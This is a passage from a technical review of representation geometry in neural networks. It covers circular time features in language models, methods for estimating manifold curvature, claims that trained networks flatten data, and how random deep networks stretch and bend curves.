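Tiblias and colleagues applied the method to dates, times of day, durations and other expressions of time in three families of models. The best-fitting shapes were lines, circles and clusters. They were similar across models but changed with the question in the prompt. Adding noise to the subspaces that the method identified made the models' answers worse, while equivalent noise in random subspaces had almost no effect.

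A low stress shows that some projection of the activations has the candidate shape, but the activations may have a different shape in other directions. For example, points on a half circle fit a straight line with a stress of only 0.014 when projected onto the diameter. Comparing candidate shapes can still identify the right one, since a half circle would fit these points perfectly. However, Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that scores for different shapes are often close, and they use significance tests to separate them.

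Concepts with few values are harder to test. The twelve month vectors in Karkada and colleagues' theory span eleven dimensions, so a linear map can be found that places them in any chosen arrangement. Testing the map on new sentences about the same months would not reveal that the fit was arbitrary, but testing it on values that were not used to fit it, such as new dates, could.

### From a picture to a manifold

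A jagged path can look smooth when projected onto its leading principal components. One example is a random walk of 150 points in 4,096 dimensions, with steps of fixed size. Successive steps are almost perpendicular, yet the coordinates along the leading components are close to cosine waves. The path forms an arc when plotted on the first two components, and the first six hold about 91% of the variance, not far below the 95% for the character counts.

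The cause is similar to that of the month circle, since the distance between two points depends only on how many steps separate them. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on neuroscience data, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn more generally that simple patterns found by reducing dimensions can mislead.

An arc or a wave in such a plot is therefore weak evidence of a smooth curve, although it does show that neighbouring values have similar activations. The order of the points is also informative. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring the starting point and direction, and twelve months in about 20 million, so the calendar order is unlikely to appear by chance unless someone chose the plot because it showed that order.

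The causal tests show that the models use these subspaces, because changing the activations within them changes the predictions. The character-count test also shows that the differences between averages affect predictions in individual sentences, since it left the rest of each activation in place. But swapping one average for another would probably also work if the averages lay on a jagged path, provided that its leading components held most of the differences between values. The attention heads are better evidence about the shape, because they match character counts to line widths at a nearly constant offset along two curves.

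Averaging can also hide how widely activations spread. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that ended in a day of the week. In the plane of the ring, the typical spread around each day's average was 0.65 times the ring's radius, while the averages of neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. They then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the mean of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, so the ring exists in individual texts, and most of the original spread came from the rest of the sentence shifting all seven days together.

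The evidence that the circle is continuous between the days is weaker. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous circle of time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect with clock times, but the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size, and steering activations along the ring barely changed the hour that the model predicted.

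Sentences that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. The activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed close to one day's direction. These results favour seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

Researchers have mostly studied concepts that they already knew to be ordered, so the known examples provide little evidence about how common such curves are. Engels and colleagues searched less selectively but found few multidimensional features that they could interpret. They did not know whether others were absent or their method had missed them.

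The evidence for a continuous representation is stronger for character counts than for weekdays. Probes that predicted the exact count from a single activation were typically wrong by about 5 characters, which suggests that the activations for 42 characters overlap with those for 37 and 47. If so, individual activations fill the gaps between the averages for neighbouring counts, whereas weekday activations cluster around seven points once the effect of context is removed.

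## How curvature is measured, and whether trained networks flatten their data

One number at each point describes how sharply a curve bends, but a surface needs more than one because it can bend by different amounts in different directions.

### The curvature of a surface

Take a point on a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space, and use coordinates x₁ to x_k in the tangent plane at that point. The remaining d − k perpendicular directions are called *normals*. Close to the point, the height of the surface above the plane along normal α is approximately

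$$y_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} h^{\alpha}_{ij}\,x_i x_j$$

There is no constant or linear term because the plane is tangent to the surface at that point. For each normal α, the numbers h form a k-by-k matrix $H^\alpha$, and these matrices together make up the *second fundamental form*. It maps two vectors u and v in the tangent plane to a vector B(u, v) whose component along α is $u^T H^\alpha v$. If u has length 1, the length of B(u, u) is the extrinsic curvature in the direction u.

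The eigenvalues of $H^\alpha$ are the *principal curvatures* for that normal. They are 1/R and 0 for a tube of radius R, both 1/R for a sphere of radius R, and 1 and −1 at the centre of the saddle y = (x₁² − x₂²)/2. A 20-dimensional surface in 4,096 dimensions has 4,076 independent normals at every point, and so 81,520 principal curvatures, which means any single "curvature" value for a network layer summarises many numbers.

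The second fundamental form also determines the intrinsic curvature. For perpendicular unit directions u and v, the *Gauss equation* gives

$$K(u,v) = B(u,u)\cdot B(v,v) - |B(u,v)|^2$$

The intrinsic curvature is 0 for the tube, 1/R² for the ball and −1 for the saddle. The surface formed by adding twenty circles in perpendicular planes has extrinsic curvature everywhere, but its intrinsic curvature is also 0 because each circle bends in a direction perpendicular to all the others.

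### The metric that a layer induces

A layer's *Jacobian* J is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. A small step v in the input moves the output by about Jv, whose squared length is $v^T J^T J v$. The matrix $J^TJ$ is the *induced metric*. If a layer doubles the first of two coordinates and keeps the second, $J^TJ$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal.

The induced metric determines only intrinsic curvature. The map

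$$f(x_1, x_2) = \left(R\cos\frac{x_1}{R},\ R\sin\frac{x_1}{R},\ x_2\right)$$

rolls a flat sheet into a tube, yet $J^TJ$ is the identity matrix everywhere, exactly as if the sheet had stayed flat. Detecting the roll requires second derivatives.

Second derivatives are hard to use as a measure of curvature in networks with the ReLU function, max(0, x), because these networks are linear except along creases. *Emergence of robust memory manifolds* (2021), which studies the stable states of networks that store memories, finds that the extrinsic curvature of such piecewise-linear functions is identically zero. A quadratic fitted across a crease is curved, but how much depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For ReLU itself, the best quadratic fit on the interval from −r to r has a second derivative of 0.94/r, which doubles each time the interval halves. The curvature of a ReLU network's activations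 therefore has a definite value only at a chosen scale.

Intrinsic curvature also depends on how one measures distance. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* defines a metric in which two activations are close if they lead to similar next-token probabilities, but the paper's curvature measurements use ordinary distances.

### Four ways to estimate curvature

The most direct method fits a quadratic surface to a point's neighbours. It finds the tangent plane by principal component analysis, fits the height along each normal as a quadratic function of position in the plane, and calculates the eigenvalues of the fitted matrices. The method assumes that the manifold's dimension is known and that the point has many close neighbours. Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, tested their version on two-dimensional spheres and ellipsoids,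 and its error fell towards zero as they added samples.

A second approach fits a model of the whole surface and differentiates the model. In an autoencoder, for example, the decoder maps a few coordinates z to a point in the full space, so its derivatives describe a surface. *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (2023) gives a measure based on the matrix

$$T = J(J^TJ)^{-1}J^T$$

which projects any vector onto the tangent plane. The faster T changes along the surface, the greater the extrinsic curvature. On a circle of radius R, the measure equals 2/R².

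A decoder's second derivatives can be large even when the surface it produces is flat, because they also depend on how the coordinates are spaced along the surface. For example, a point at position t³ along a straight line accelerates as t increases, although the line does not bend. *Γ-VAE* (2024) therefore separates extrinsic curvature from this coordinate effect, which statisticians call *parameter-effects curvature*.

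In *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows*, Bouss, Nestler and colleagues (2025) used an invertible network instead of an autoencoder. They trained it to map brain recordings to a simple distribution, with an extra loss term that concentrated the important variation in the first few coordinates. They then approximated the inverse map by a quadratic function to calculate intrinsic curvature. They found saddle-shaped manifolds in recordings from 774 channels in macaque visual cortex.

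In all these cases, the measured curvature is that of the fitted model, which may be smoother or rougher than the data. *On Explicit Curvature Regularization in Deep Generative Models* (2023) reports that penalizing curvature during training makes autoencoders more resistant to noise in motion-capture data. Researchers who measure curvature this way should therefore check whether their estimate changes with the strength of such penalties.

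The third method, which Robinson and colleagues used for token embeddings, compares the volume of a small ball on the surface with that of a flat ball of the same radius. If the points are evenly spread, the difference gives the scalar curvature, which is a sum of intrinsic curvatures.

The method also requires distances along the surface. On an ordinary sphere, the area within a straight-line distance r of a point is exactly πr², the same as on a flat plane, so counting neighbours by straight-line distance would miss its curvature. Neighbour counts for activations normally use straight-line distances.

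Discrete Ricci curvature, the fourth method, replaces the surface with a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours. The version due to Yann Ollivier gives an edge between u and v the curvature

$$1 - \frac{W(u,v)}{d(u,v)}$$

Here d(u, v) is the number of steps between u and v, and W is the smallest average distance that sand spread evenly over the neighbours of u must travel to be spread evenly over the neighbours of v. An edge of a triangle has curvature 1/2. An edge that joins two otherwise separate branches has curvature −2/3 if each end has three neighbours. Edges inside tight clusters usually have positive curvature, and bridges between clusters have negative curvature.

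Robin Forman's version, which is faster to compute, gives each edge a curvature of 4 minus the sum of the neighbour counts at its two ends. If every point has ten neighbours, every edge has curvature −16, whatever the shape of the data.

*Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow* (Hehl, von Renesse and Weber, 2025) cites results showing that the Ricci curvature of a graph built from sampled points approaches that of the underlying surface when the sample is dense enough. When the sample is sparse, the graph's curvature may mostly measure clustering.

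### Noise, neighbours and scale

On a circle of radius 10, a step of 2 along the tangent ends about 0.2 from the circle. If each coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional activation also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise vector has a typical length of 0.01 × √4096, or 0.64, which is more than three times the 0.2 caused by the bend. A point's total distance from the tangent line would be about 0.67 with the bend and 0.64 without it.

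A network returns the same activation every time it processes the same input, so this "noise" is variation in other features. It can also make a straight line appear curved. One way to estimate curvature is to take three points spaced 2 apart and divide the difference between the two steps by 2². With the same noise, this would give a curvature of about 0.39 for a straight line, compared with the circle's true curvature of 0.1.

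Averaging over more neighbours reduces the noise, but fitting a surface requires many neighbours. A quadratic function on a 20-dimensional tangent plane has 231 coefficients (1 constant, 20 linear and 210 quadratic), and each of the 4,076 normal directions needs its own function. With fewer than 231 neighbours, infinitely many quadratics fit equally well. If points were spread evenly over a 20-dimensional sphere of radius 10, about 3 × 10¹⁷ points would be needed for 231 to lie within a distance of 2 of a given point. Real samples have thousands of points, so a neighbourhood containing 231 of them is much wider.

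Curvature scales as one over length, so comparisons between layers also need a common scale. Multiplying curvature by the typical distance of the activations from their mean removes the effect of size, so every circle has a value of 1 whatever its radius.

### The early evidence for flattening

Deep networks supposedly flatten data as they process it, turning tangled surfaces into ones that a final linear layer can separate. Kaufman and Azencot's review describes a 2015 paper by Brahma, Wu and She, *Why Deep Learning Works*, that supports this idea. Brahma and colleagues applied deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network, to Swiss-roll data and images of faces, and concluded that the manifold becomes flatter with depth. They estimated curvature from distances through a graph of neighbouring points, a method that Kaufman and Azencot consider less reliable when the data are sparse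 and high-dimensional.

A method based on path lengths tends to detect large-scale bending. The path along half a circle is 1.57 times as long as the straight line between its ends. Adding ripples 0.001 high and 0.1 long to a straight line of length 1 makes the path only about 0.1% longer, but its curvature reaches 4, compared with 1 for a half circle of radius 1. A layer that turned the half circle into the rippled line would flatten the data as measured by path lengths but bend it more sharply as measured by second derivatives.

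In *Representation Learning via Manifold Flattening and Reconstruction*, Psenka, Pai and colleagues (2023) use the strictest definition of flatness, which requires a manifold's second fundamental form to be zero everywhere. They build networks that flatten data by design, repeatedly fitting a quadratic to one patch and removing its bend. They also argue that any successful network with a linear last layer has "linearized" its problem. That is true of the task, but the data can still be curved, since a straight line can separate two parallel wavy curves if they are far enough apart.

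### Curvature in image classifiers

Kaufman and Azencot measured curvature in 12 image classifiers, six trained on CIFAR-10 and six on CIFAR-100, which are data sets of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. For each layer, they averaged the absolute values of all the principal curvatures. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this average was 0.00016 at the input, rose steeply in the first layers, stayed around 0.1, then jumped to 3.0 at the output. The other networks had similar profiles.

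In untrained networks, curvature fell to almost zero in the last layers, so the high final value in trained networks must result from training. This final curvature also grew during training relative to the network's average curvature, and was higher in more accurate networks.

These results concern unusual neighbourhoods, which weakens their apparent conflict with the claim that networks flatten data. Real photographs are too far apart for a quadratic fit, so Kaufman and Azencot created 1,024 altered copies of each one. They used singular value decomposition to split each photograph into simple patterns, then removed every possible combination of the ten weakest. Each copy is the original minus some of the same ten patterns, so all 1,024 lie in a flat ten-dimensional subspace, and the curvature at the input is near zero whatever the shape of the set of natural images. Each pattern is also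 either present or absent, and two positions along a direction are too few to tell a bend from a slope.

The experiment measures how much a network bends a small flat patch, not whether it flattens a curved data set. Flattening curved data can even require bending flat patches. For example, a map that unrolls the Swiss roll must bend any flat sheet that cuts across the windings. The removed patterns are details that barely change the image, so the patches probably do not follow variations such as pose or lighting either.

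The jump at the end may come from shrinking or uneven stretching rather than bending. In ResNet18 it occurs between the average-pooling layer and the output, which are connected by a single linear map with a constant added. Such a map can change the curvature of an already curved surface in these ways, but it cannot bend a flat one.

The number of dimensions also falls, from 512 to 10 in the CIFAR-10 network. This alone can raise the measured curvature, because Kaufman and Azencot average over all normals, including those along which the surface does not bend. An ordinary sphere of radius 1 bends along only one normal. In 512 dimensions it has 510 normals, so its mean curvature is 1/510. In 10 dimensions the same sphere has 8 normals and a mean curvature of 1/8, which is about 64 times higher.

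The differences between data sets are consistent with this explanation. The final rise was smaller for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, and mild for a network trained on ImageNet, where networks normally have 1,000 outputs. Kaufman and Azencot also trained networks on 10, 20 and up to 100 of the CIFAR-100 classes and found that those with a larger final rise were more accurate. But networks trained on fewer classes have an easier task, and if they also had fewer outputs, that alone would produce a larger rise.

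The number of outputs cannot explain the changes during training, or the difference between networks with and without regularization on the same data. Training may have changed the curvature by changing scale, since a classifier that learns to ignore faint details contracts the patches, and contraction raises curvature. Kaufman and Azencot do not describe rescaling the layers. Repeating the experiment with each patch scaled to the same size would test this explanation.

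They also found no consistent relationship between curvature and the gap between linear and intrinsic dimension, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of curvature. This held for all three methods they used to estimate intrinsic dimension. In ResNet18, for example, the gap was large in both of the first two layers they measured, but curvature was low in the first and much higher in the second.

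### Comparisons with Ricci flow

Ricci flow is a process that changes the metric g of a surface over time according to

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial t} = -2\,\mathrm{Ric}(g)$$

where Ric is the Ricci curvature, an average of intrinsic curvatures. Regions of positive curvature shrink and regions of negative curvature expand. Two round lumps joined by a saddle-shaped neck would contract while the neck stretched, much as a classifier gathers each class together and separates it from the others.

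*Deep learning as Ricci flow* (Baptista, Barp and colleagues, 2024) tested the analogy on more than 1,500 small classifiers. At each layer, the researchers built a neighbour graph of the test data, then separately summed the Forman curvatures of its edges and the shortest-path distances between all pairs of points. Across layers, they correlated total curvature with the change in total distance from that layer to the next. A negative correlation means that distances grow more where curvature is lower, as in Ricci flow. They generally found this pattern, and it was stronger in more accurate networks.

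The correlation is weak evidence for a flow. Adding up Forman's formula gives

$$\text{total curvature} = 4E - \sum_i \deg(i)^2$$

where E is the number of edges and deg(i) is the number of neighbours of point i. The total is lower in graphs with more edges or more highly connected points, which also tend to have shorter paths. If a layer happens to have a low total distance, the next layer's total will probably be higher, even if the layers are unrelated. Low curvature would then precede an increase in distance without any flow. Shuffling the order of the layers would show how much of the correlation arises in this way. The shallower networks also had only five layers, which leaves four data points for each correlation.

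Hehl and colleagues looked at individual points instead of totals, in over 20,000 networks trained to separate two classes. For each point, they correlated its average Ollivier curvature with the change in distance to its neighbours at the next layer. On real images, the mean correlation varied with the classes and the network's size, from −0.27 for shirts and dresses to −0.76 for cars and planes, and between 73% and 98.5% of points had a negative correlation.

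Here, too, changes to the graph could produce the correlation. If distance means the number of steps in the graph, as the paper's notation suggests, then a point's neighbours all start at distance 1 and cannot get closer. Removing an edge inside a tight cluster usually leaves a two-step route between the points it joined, while removing an edge between clusters can force a long detour. Random rewiring would therefore increase distances most between clusters, where curvature is lowest. The correlations became more negative early in training, so learning affects them, but comparing trained networks with randomly rewired graphs would show whether anything like Ricci flow is needed to explain them.

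Hehl and colleagues also prove that a wide linear layer with random weights probably leaves the neighbour graph unchanged, because it nearly preserves distances. For 1,000 points, their bound on the probability is informative only for layers more than about 370 units wide, but their trained networks were 15 to 50 units wide. The result that ReLU can rearrange the graph does not depend on width.

Another of their measures is the gap between the curvature of edges within a class and that of edges between classes. On handwritten digits, this gap collapsed in later layers, but it grew steadily after they removed 5 misclassified images out of 1,000, so a few points can reverse such a trend.

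Even a perfect match with Ricci flow would not imply flattening, because the flow tends to even out curvature rather than remove it. A sphere, for example, shrinks under the flow, and its intrinsic curvature rises from 1 at radius 1 to 4 at radius 1/2.

### Low curvature in language models

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports low curvature in six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-2 XL, using about 1,800 hidden states per layer. For each state, it finds the directions in which the nearest neighbours vary most and calculates the share of the neighbours' variance that lies outside those directions. This share was on the order of 10⁻⁵ in every layer. The paper concludes that a tangent plane approximates the hidden states well, as expected if they lie on a smooth manifold.

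The residual depends on the size of the neighbourhood as well as the curvature, so it does not measure curvature by itself. For a short arc that extends a distance r in each direction on a circle of radius R, the residual share is about r²/(15R²). A share of 10⁻⁵ means that r is about 1.2% of R. Any smooth curve has a residual share this small if the neighbourhood is small enough.

With only 1,800 states, the neighbourhoods are unlikely to be small. In a flat 20-dimensional disc, for example, the ten states nearest the centre would reach 77% of the way to the edge. A residual of 10⁻⁵ over such a wide region would be remarkable, and there are simpler explanations. Ten points always fit exactly into a nine-dimensional plane, so if the number of directions kept is close to the number of neighbours, the residual will be tiny even for random noise. The paper's account of the measurement gives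 neither number. A few very large coordinates could have the same effect. If one direction has 100,000 times as much variance as all the others combined, the residual is at most 10⁻⁵ whatever shape the states form in the other directions.

The second measurement is the rotation of the tangent plane between neighbouring states. The paper describes this rotation as bounded, but that is true of any finite sample, because the angle between two planes never exceeds 90 degrees and every finite sample has a largest rate of rotation. The value would be informative if it were well below that of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, but the paper does not make this comparison.

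These measurements also don't conflict with the rippled curve for character counts. Tracing that curve requires varying the count while averaging over everything else, but neighbouring hidden states in a random sample differ in many ways at once.

### Whether the disagreement is about facts

The studies compare different sets of points and use "flat" in different senses.

| Study | Points examined | Quantity | Change with depth |
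|---|---|---|---|
| Brahma and colleagues | Swiss roll, face images | Curvature from distances along a neighbour graph | Falls |
| Kaufman and Azencot | Altered copies of one image | Mean absolute principal curvature | Rises, levels off, rises again |
| Hehl and colleagues | Images from two classes | Correlation of graph curvature with later expansion | Negative overall; no test of flattening |
| *Latent Semantic Manifolds* | Hidden states from text | Variance outside a local plane | Low and broadly stable |

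Kaufman and Azencot note that researchers who study mixup, which trains networks on blends of images, define flatness differently, calling a representation flatter when fewer directions carry significant variance. In Kaufman and Azencot's own tests, mixup reduced curvature about tenfold in most layers, while a variant that blends hidden states barely changed it.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about definitions, and none of these results establishes whether trained networks generally flatten natural data. A more direct test would use computer-generated images of one object as it turns in very small steps. Because only the object's angle would vary, the images would trace a known curve without noise from other features. Researchers could follow that curve through each layer of trained and untrained networks, rescale it to a common size, and report its curvature and the ratio of its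 length to the straight-line distance between its ends.

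## Curvature in deep networks with random weights

An untrained network with many layers already changes the shape of a curve passed through it, so it is a natural control for claims about what training does. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) calculates how networks with random weights stretch and bend a circle.

### How far apart two inputs end up

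In these networks, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a nonlinear function φ. This function is typically tanh, which maps every number into the range −1 to 1. The weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of neurons in the previous layer. The biases have variance σ_b². Dividing by N keeps the typical size of the sums the same for layers of any width.

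For a single input, let $q_l$ be the average squared sum in layer l. In a wide layer the sums follow a Gaussian distribution with variance $q_l$, so the next value depends only on the last one:

$$q_l = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varphi\left(\sqrt{q_{l-1}}\,z\right)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2$$

Here z is a standard Gaussian variable and E is the average over z. With tanh, q usually settles at a fixed value q\* within about 4 layers. After that, every input's representation has about the same length.

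For two inputs of equal length, the remaining question is the angle between them. Let c be the cosine of that angle, which Poole and colleagues call the correlation. If c is close to 1, each layer multiplies the gap 1 − c by

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varphi'\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\right)^2\right]$$

The squared distance between two points of equal length is proportional to 1 − c, so a layer also multiplies small squared distances by χ₁. If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the *ordered phase*, and all inputs converge to the same point. If χ₁ is above 1, it is in the *chaotic phase*, and nearby inputs move apart until their correlation settles at a lower value. With large enough weights, that value is 0. Correlations take about 20 layers to settle, much longer than lengths.

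The formulas have exact solutions if φ is the error function, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh. With no biases and σ_w² = 3.79, χ₁ is 1.5, and the correlation between two inputs falls from 0.99 to 0.71 after ten layers and 0.19 after twenty.

### What happens to a circle

Poole and colleagues then fed in a whole circle of inputs, with a radius that matched q\*. Let $g_l$ be the squared speed at which the point in layer l moves as the input goes around the circle, and $\kappa_l$ the curvature of its path, both rescaled so that they do not depend on the width. In wide layers,

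$$g_l = \chi_1\, g_{l-1}, \qquad \kappa_l^2 = \frac{\kappa_{l-1}^2}{\chi_1} + \frac{3\chi_2}{\chi_1^2}$$

where χ₂ has the same formula as χ₁ but with the second derivative φ″ in place of φ′. Each layer multiplies the curve's length by √χ₁. Stretching a curve makes its existing bends gentler, so the old curvature shrinks by the same factor. The term with χ₂ is new bending, which comes from the curvature of φ itself.

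In the chaotic phase, the two effects balance and the curvature settles at a constant:

$$\kappa^{*2} = \frac{3\chi_2}{\chi_1(\chi_1 - 1)}$$

The curve's length keeps growing, however. If χ₁ is 1.5, the curve becomes about 58 (1.5¹⁰) times as long after twenty layers. Since every point stays at about the same distance from the origin, the curve has to wind around to fit the extra length.

*Total turning* is a good measure of the winding. It is the length of the path that the curve's unit tangent traces on a sphere. When the curvature is constant, total turning equals curvature times length, and for a circle it is 2π, or one full turn. In the error-function example, the curvature settles at about 3.6 times the original circle's, so the total turning after twenty layers is about 205 full turns.

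The recursions also give the behaviour in the ordered phase and at the boundary. The table is for networks with biases, because without them a tanh network in the ordered phase shrinks every input to zero.

| χ₁ | Length | Local curvature | Total turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Shrinks exponentially | Grows exponentially | Approaches a limit |
| Exactly 1 | Stays constant | Grows roughly as the square root of depth | Grows roughly as the square root of depth |
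| Above 1 | Grows exponentially | Approaches a constant | Grows exponentially |

Local curvature is therefore a poor measure of a curve's complexity. It rises without limit in the ordered phase, even though the network is only shrinking the curve to a point, and it levels off in the chaotic phase, while the curve becomes increasingly tangled. A study that reports rising curvature should also report the curve's length.

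In the chaotic network, the curve's radius of curvature stays constant with depth. Its bends seem to get tighter in two-dimensional projections, which Poole and colleagues explain as an artifact of squeezing a high-dimensional curve into a plane.

They also prove that width cannot replace depth. When a circle passes through a single hidden layer of N tanh neurons, each neuron's input rises once and falls once, so its output changes by at most 4 in total, and the resulting curve's length is at most 4N. Dividing by √N to make widths comparable gives a limit of 4√N, so quadrupling the width only doubles the limit. In the chaotic example, doubling the depth from 20 to 40 layers raises the stretch from 58 to about 3,300. When the team used linear regression to fit rapidly varying functions using the networks' outputs, deeper networks did better, but widening a one-layer network to 10,000 neurons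 did not help.

### Does a random network untangle anything?

In the same paper, Poole and colleagues also studied the curvature of decision boundaries. A linear classifier on the last layer has a flat decision boundary in that layer's space. The inputs that map onto this boundary form a surface in input space, and the team calculated its principal curvatures numerically. Some of them grew exponentially with the network's depth. They take this as evidence that deep networks can disentangle curved surfaces, since the network maps a highly curved boundary to a flat one.

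The calculation shows that a deep network can flatten some very curved surfaces, but not that it flattens any particular surface of interest. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y − sin 20x) turns the wavy curve y = sin 20x into a straight line, but it also turns the straight line y = 0 into a wavy curve, so whether it straightens or bends the data depends on where the data lie.

A random network contains no information about which inputs belong to which class. Its weights determine which surface it flattens. The same kind of network also tangled the circle. To untangle two classes, training would have to make the flattened surface pass between them.

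### Two theorems about ReLU networks that seem to conflict

*On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2017) proves a lower bound on the expected length of a curve after it passes through a random ReLU network, and concludes that length grows exponentially with depth. *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* (Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick, 2021) proves that expected length does not grow with depth in ReLU networks with the usual starting weights.

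The size of the weights resolves the conflict. The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and each case occurs half the time, so

$$\chi_1 = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}$$

The standard initialization for ReLU networks, He initialization, sets σ_w² = 2, which makes χ₁ exactly 1, the boundary between shrinking and stretching. With σ_w² = 3, twenty wide layers lengthen a curve by a factor of about 58, and with σ_w² = 1 they shorten it by a factor of about 1,000. Large weights do produce exponential growth, as both papers report, but in practice ReLU networks do not start with weights that large.

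The published bound also contained an error. For wide layers, it implies that length grows by a factor of at least σ_w per layer. At He initialization, σ_w is √2, so length would grow at least a thousandfold over twenty layers, which contradicts the later theorem. Hanin and colleagues found that the formula was missing a 2 in the denominator, and the original researchers confirmed this to them. The corrected factor is σ_w/2, or about 0.71 at He initialization, so the lower bound shrinks with depth and is compatible with constant length. The corrected bound proves growth only when σ_w² is above 4, although growth in wide networks begins just above 2.

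In networks of finite width, the expected length even falls slightly with depth. If the input and output have the same number of dimensions, the curve's length changes on average by a factor of about

$$\exp\left(-\frac{5}{8}\sum_{l}\frac{1}{n_l}\right)$$

where $n_l$ is the width of hidden layer l. For twenty hidden layers of 100 neurons, this is about 0.88. The fall occurs because each layer multiplies a small step by a random factor whose square averages 1, and the average of such a factor is itself slightly below 1. Simulations with 500 random networks for each architecture matched the theory closely.

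Exponential growth in a curve's length also means something different in a ReLU network than in a tanh network. If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling every weight doubles the scale of the curve once per layer. After twenty layers the curve is about a million times as long, but its shape and total turning are unchanged. A tanh network cannot inflate its activations this way, so a longer curve has to wind more. A measure of complexity in a ReLU network should therefore compare a curve's length with its overall size.

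### Where a ReLU network bends

ReLU networks divide input space into regions and are linear within each one. Raghu and colleagues prove that these regions are convex with flat sides. A straight line of inputs therefore becomes a chain of straight segments, with a corner wherever a neuron switches on or off.

A random ReLU layer can bend a curve at many small corners. Suppose a circle centred on the origin passes through one such layer with N neurons and no biases. Each neuron switches on once and off once, which makes 2N corners. At each corner, one coordinate starts or stops changing, and the curve turns by about √(π/N) radians on average. With 1,000 neurons, that is 3.2 degrees at each of 2,000 corners, or about 18 full turns in total. With 4,000 neurons, each corner is about half as sharp, so the curve would look smoother, but the total is about 36 turns.

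Total turning in a ReLU layer thus depends on width and would be infinite in an infinitely wide layer. This is why the curvature recursion, which needs the second derivative of φ, does not apply to ReLU. Hanin and colleagues suspect that curvature, like length, remains modest at standard initialization, but proving this would require measuring bending at a fixed scale instead of counting tiny corners.

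### Transformers before training

A transformer processes many tokens at once, so its layers also determine how the tokens of a text move relative to one another. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) tracks this through the correlation between pairs of tokens, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. If all the tokens point in the same direction, their directions no longer distinguish them, a failure called *rank collapse*.

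A simplified model shows how attention causes it. With small random weights, each token attends to all the others almost equally, so the attention layer adds nearly the same vector to every token. Assume that there are many tokens of length 1, that every pair has correlation ρ, and that attention multiplies their average by a random matrix that preserves length on average. After the layer adds the result to each token, the new correlation is

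$$\rho' = \frac{2\rho}{1 + \rho}$$

This doubles the ratio ρ/(1 − ρ) at every layer. Tokens that start with a correlation of 0.1 reach 0.99 after ten layers.

The MLP layers can counteract this because their nonlinear functions push similar vectors apart. *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues, 2024) treats the tokens as interacting particles that move from layer to layer. It finds that without MLP layers, the tokens collapse. With them, a transformer has an ordered and a chaotic phase, much like the simpler networks, and the starting settings determine which phase it is in. The paper derives conditions on these settings under which a deep transformer can be trained.

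Normalization also affects how quickly small differences grow. In *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, Alekseev (2026) calculated how strongly random transformers amplify gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights. Many transformers apply LayerNorm, which rescales each token's activation to a standard size, before every attention and MLP layer. In these transformers, the amplification grows as a power of depth. If a tanh-like function replaces LayerNorm, the amplification grows as a stretched exponential, which is faster than any power but slower than a true exponential. The predictions matched measurements in deep vision transformers and help explain why transformers without normalization need more careful tuning.

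Growth is slow with LayerNorm because each layer adds an update of roughly fixed size to a residual stream whose norm keeps growing, so later layers change it proportionally less. If layer l amplified a difference by a factor of 1 + 1/l, a hundred layers would amplify it by a factor of 101, compared with about 4 × 10¹⁷ for a constant factor of 1.5 per layer.

### How training changes the picture

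Random networks show how depth can affect a curve without any learning. Poole and colleagues propose them as a null model against which to compare trained networks. Random networks with χ₁ above 1 amplify small differences, so amplification in a trained model is not by itself evidence of learning. This applies, for example, to the signs of deterministic chaos that Jaca and colleagues report in a trained language model.

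Training can move a network out of the regime it started in. Raghu and colleagues tracked the length of a circular path between two CIFAR-10 images through the layers of a convolutional network. At the start, with σ_w² = 2, the length did not grow exponentially with depth. The weights grew during training, and by the end the length did grow exponentially, except at layers that pool their inputs or have fewer neurons. Adding batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from a batch of inputs, shortened the path. Larger weights can lengthen a curve without bending it more, so these lengths do not show that the trained representation was more curved.

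Small networks allow more exact measurements. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained networks on inputs defined by two angles to report whether exactly one of the angles was in a given half of its circle. They used the induced metric to measure how much a layer stretches each part of the input surface. For a wide linear network trained on a similar task, they calculated that the metric before training is the same everywhere. In the trained nonlinear networks, the hidden layer stretched the surface near the class boundaries and compressed it elsewhere. This pattern must come from learning, because the stretching in a random network does not depend on the classes.

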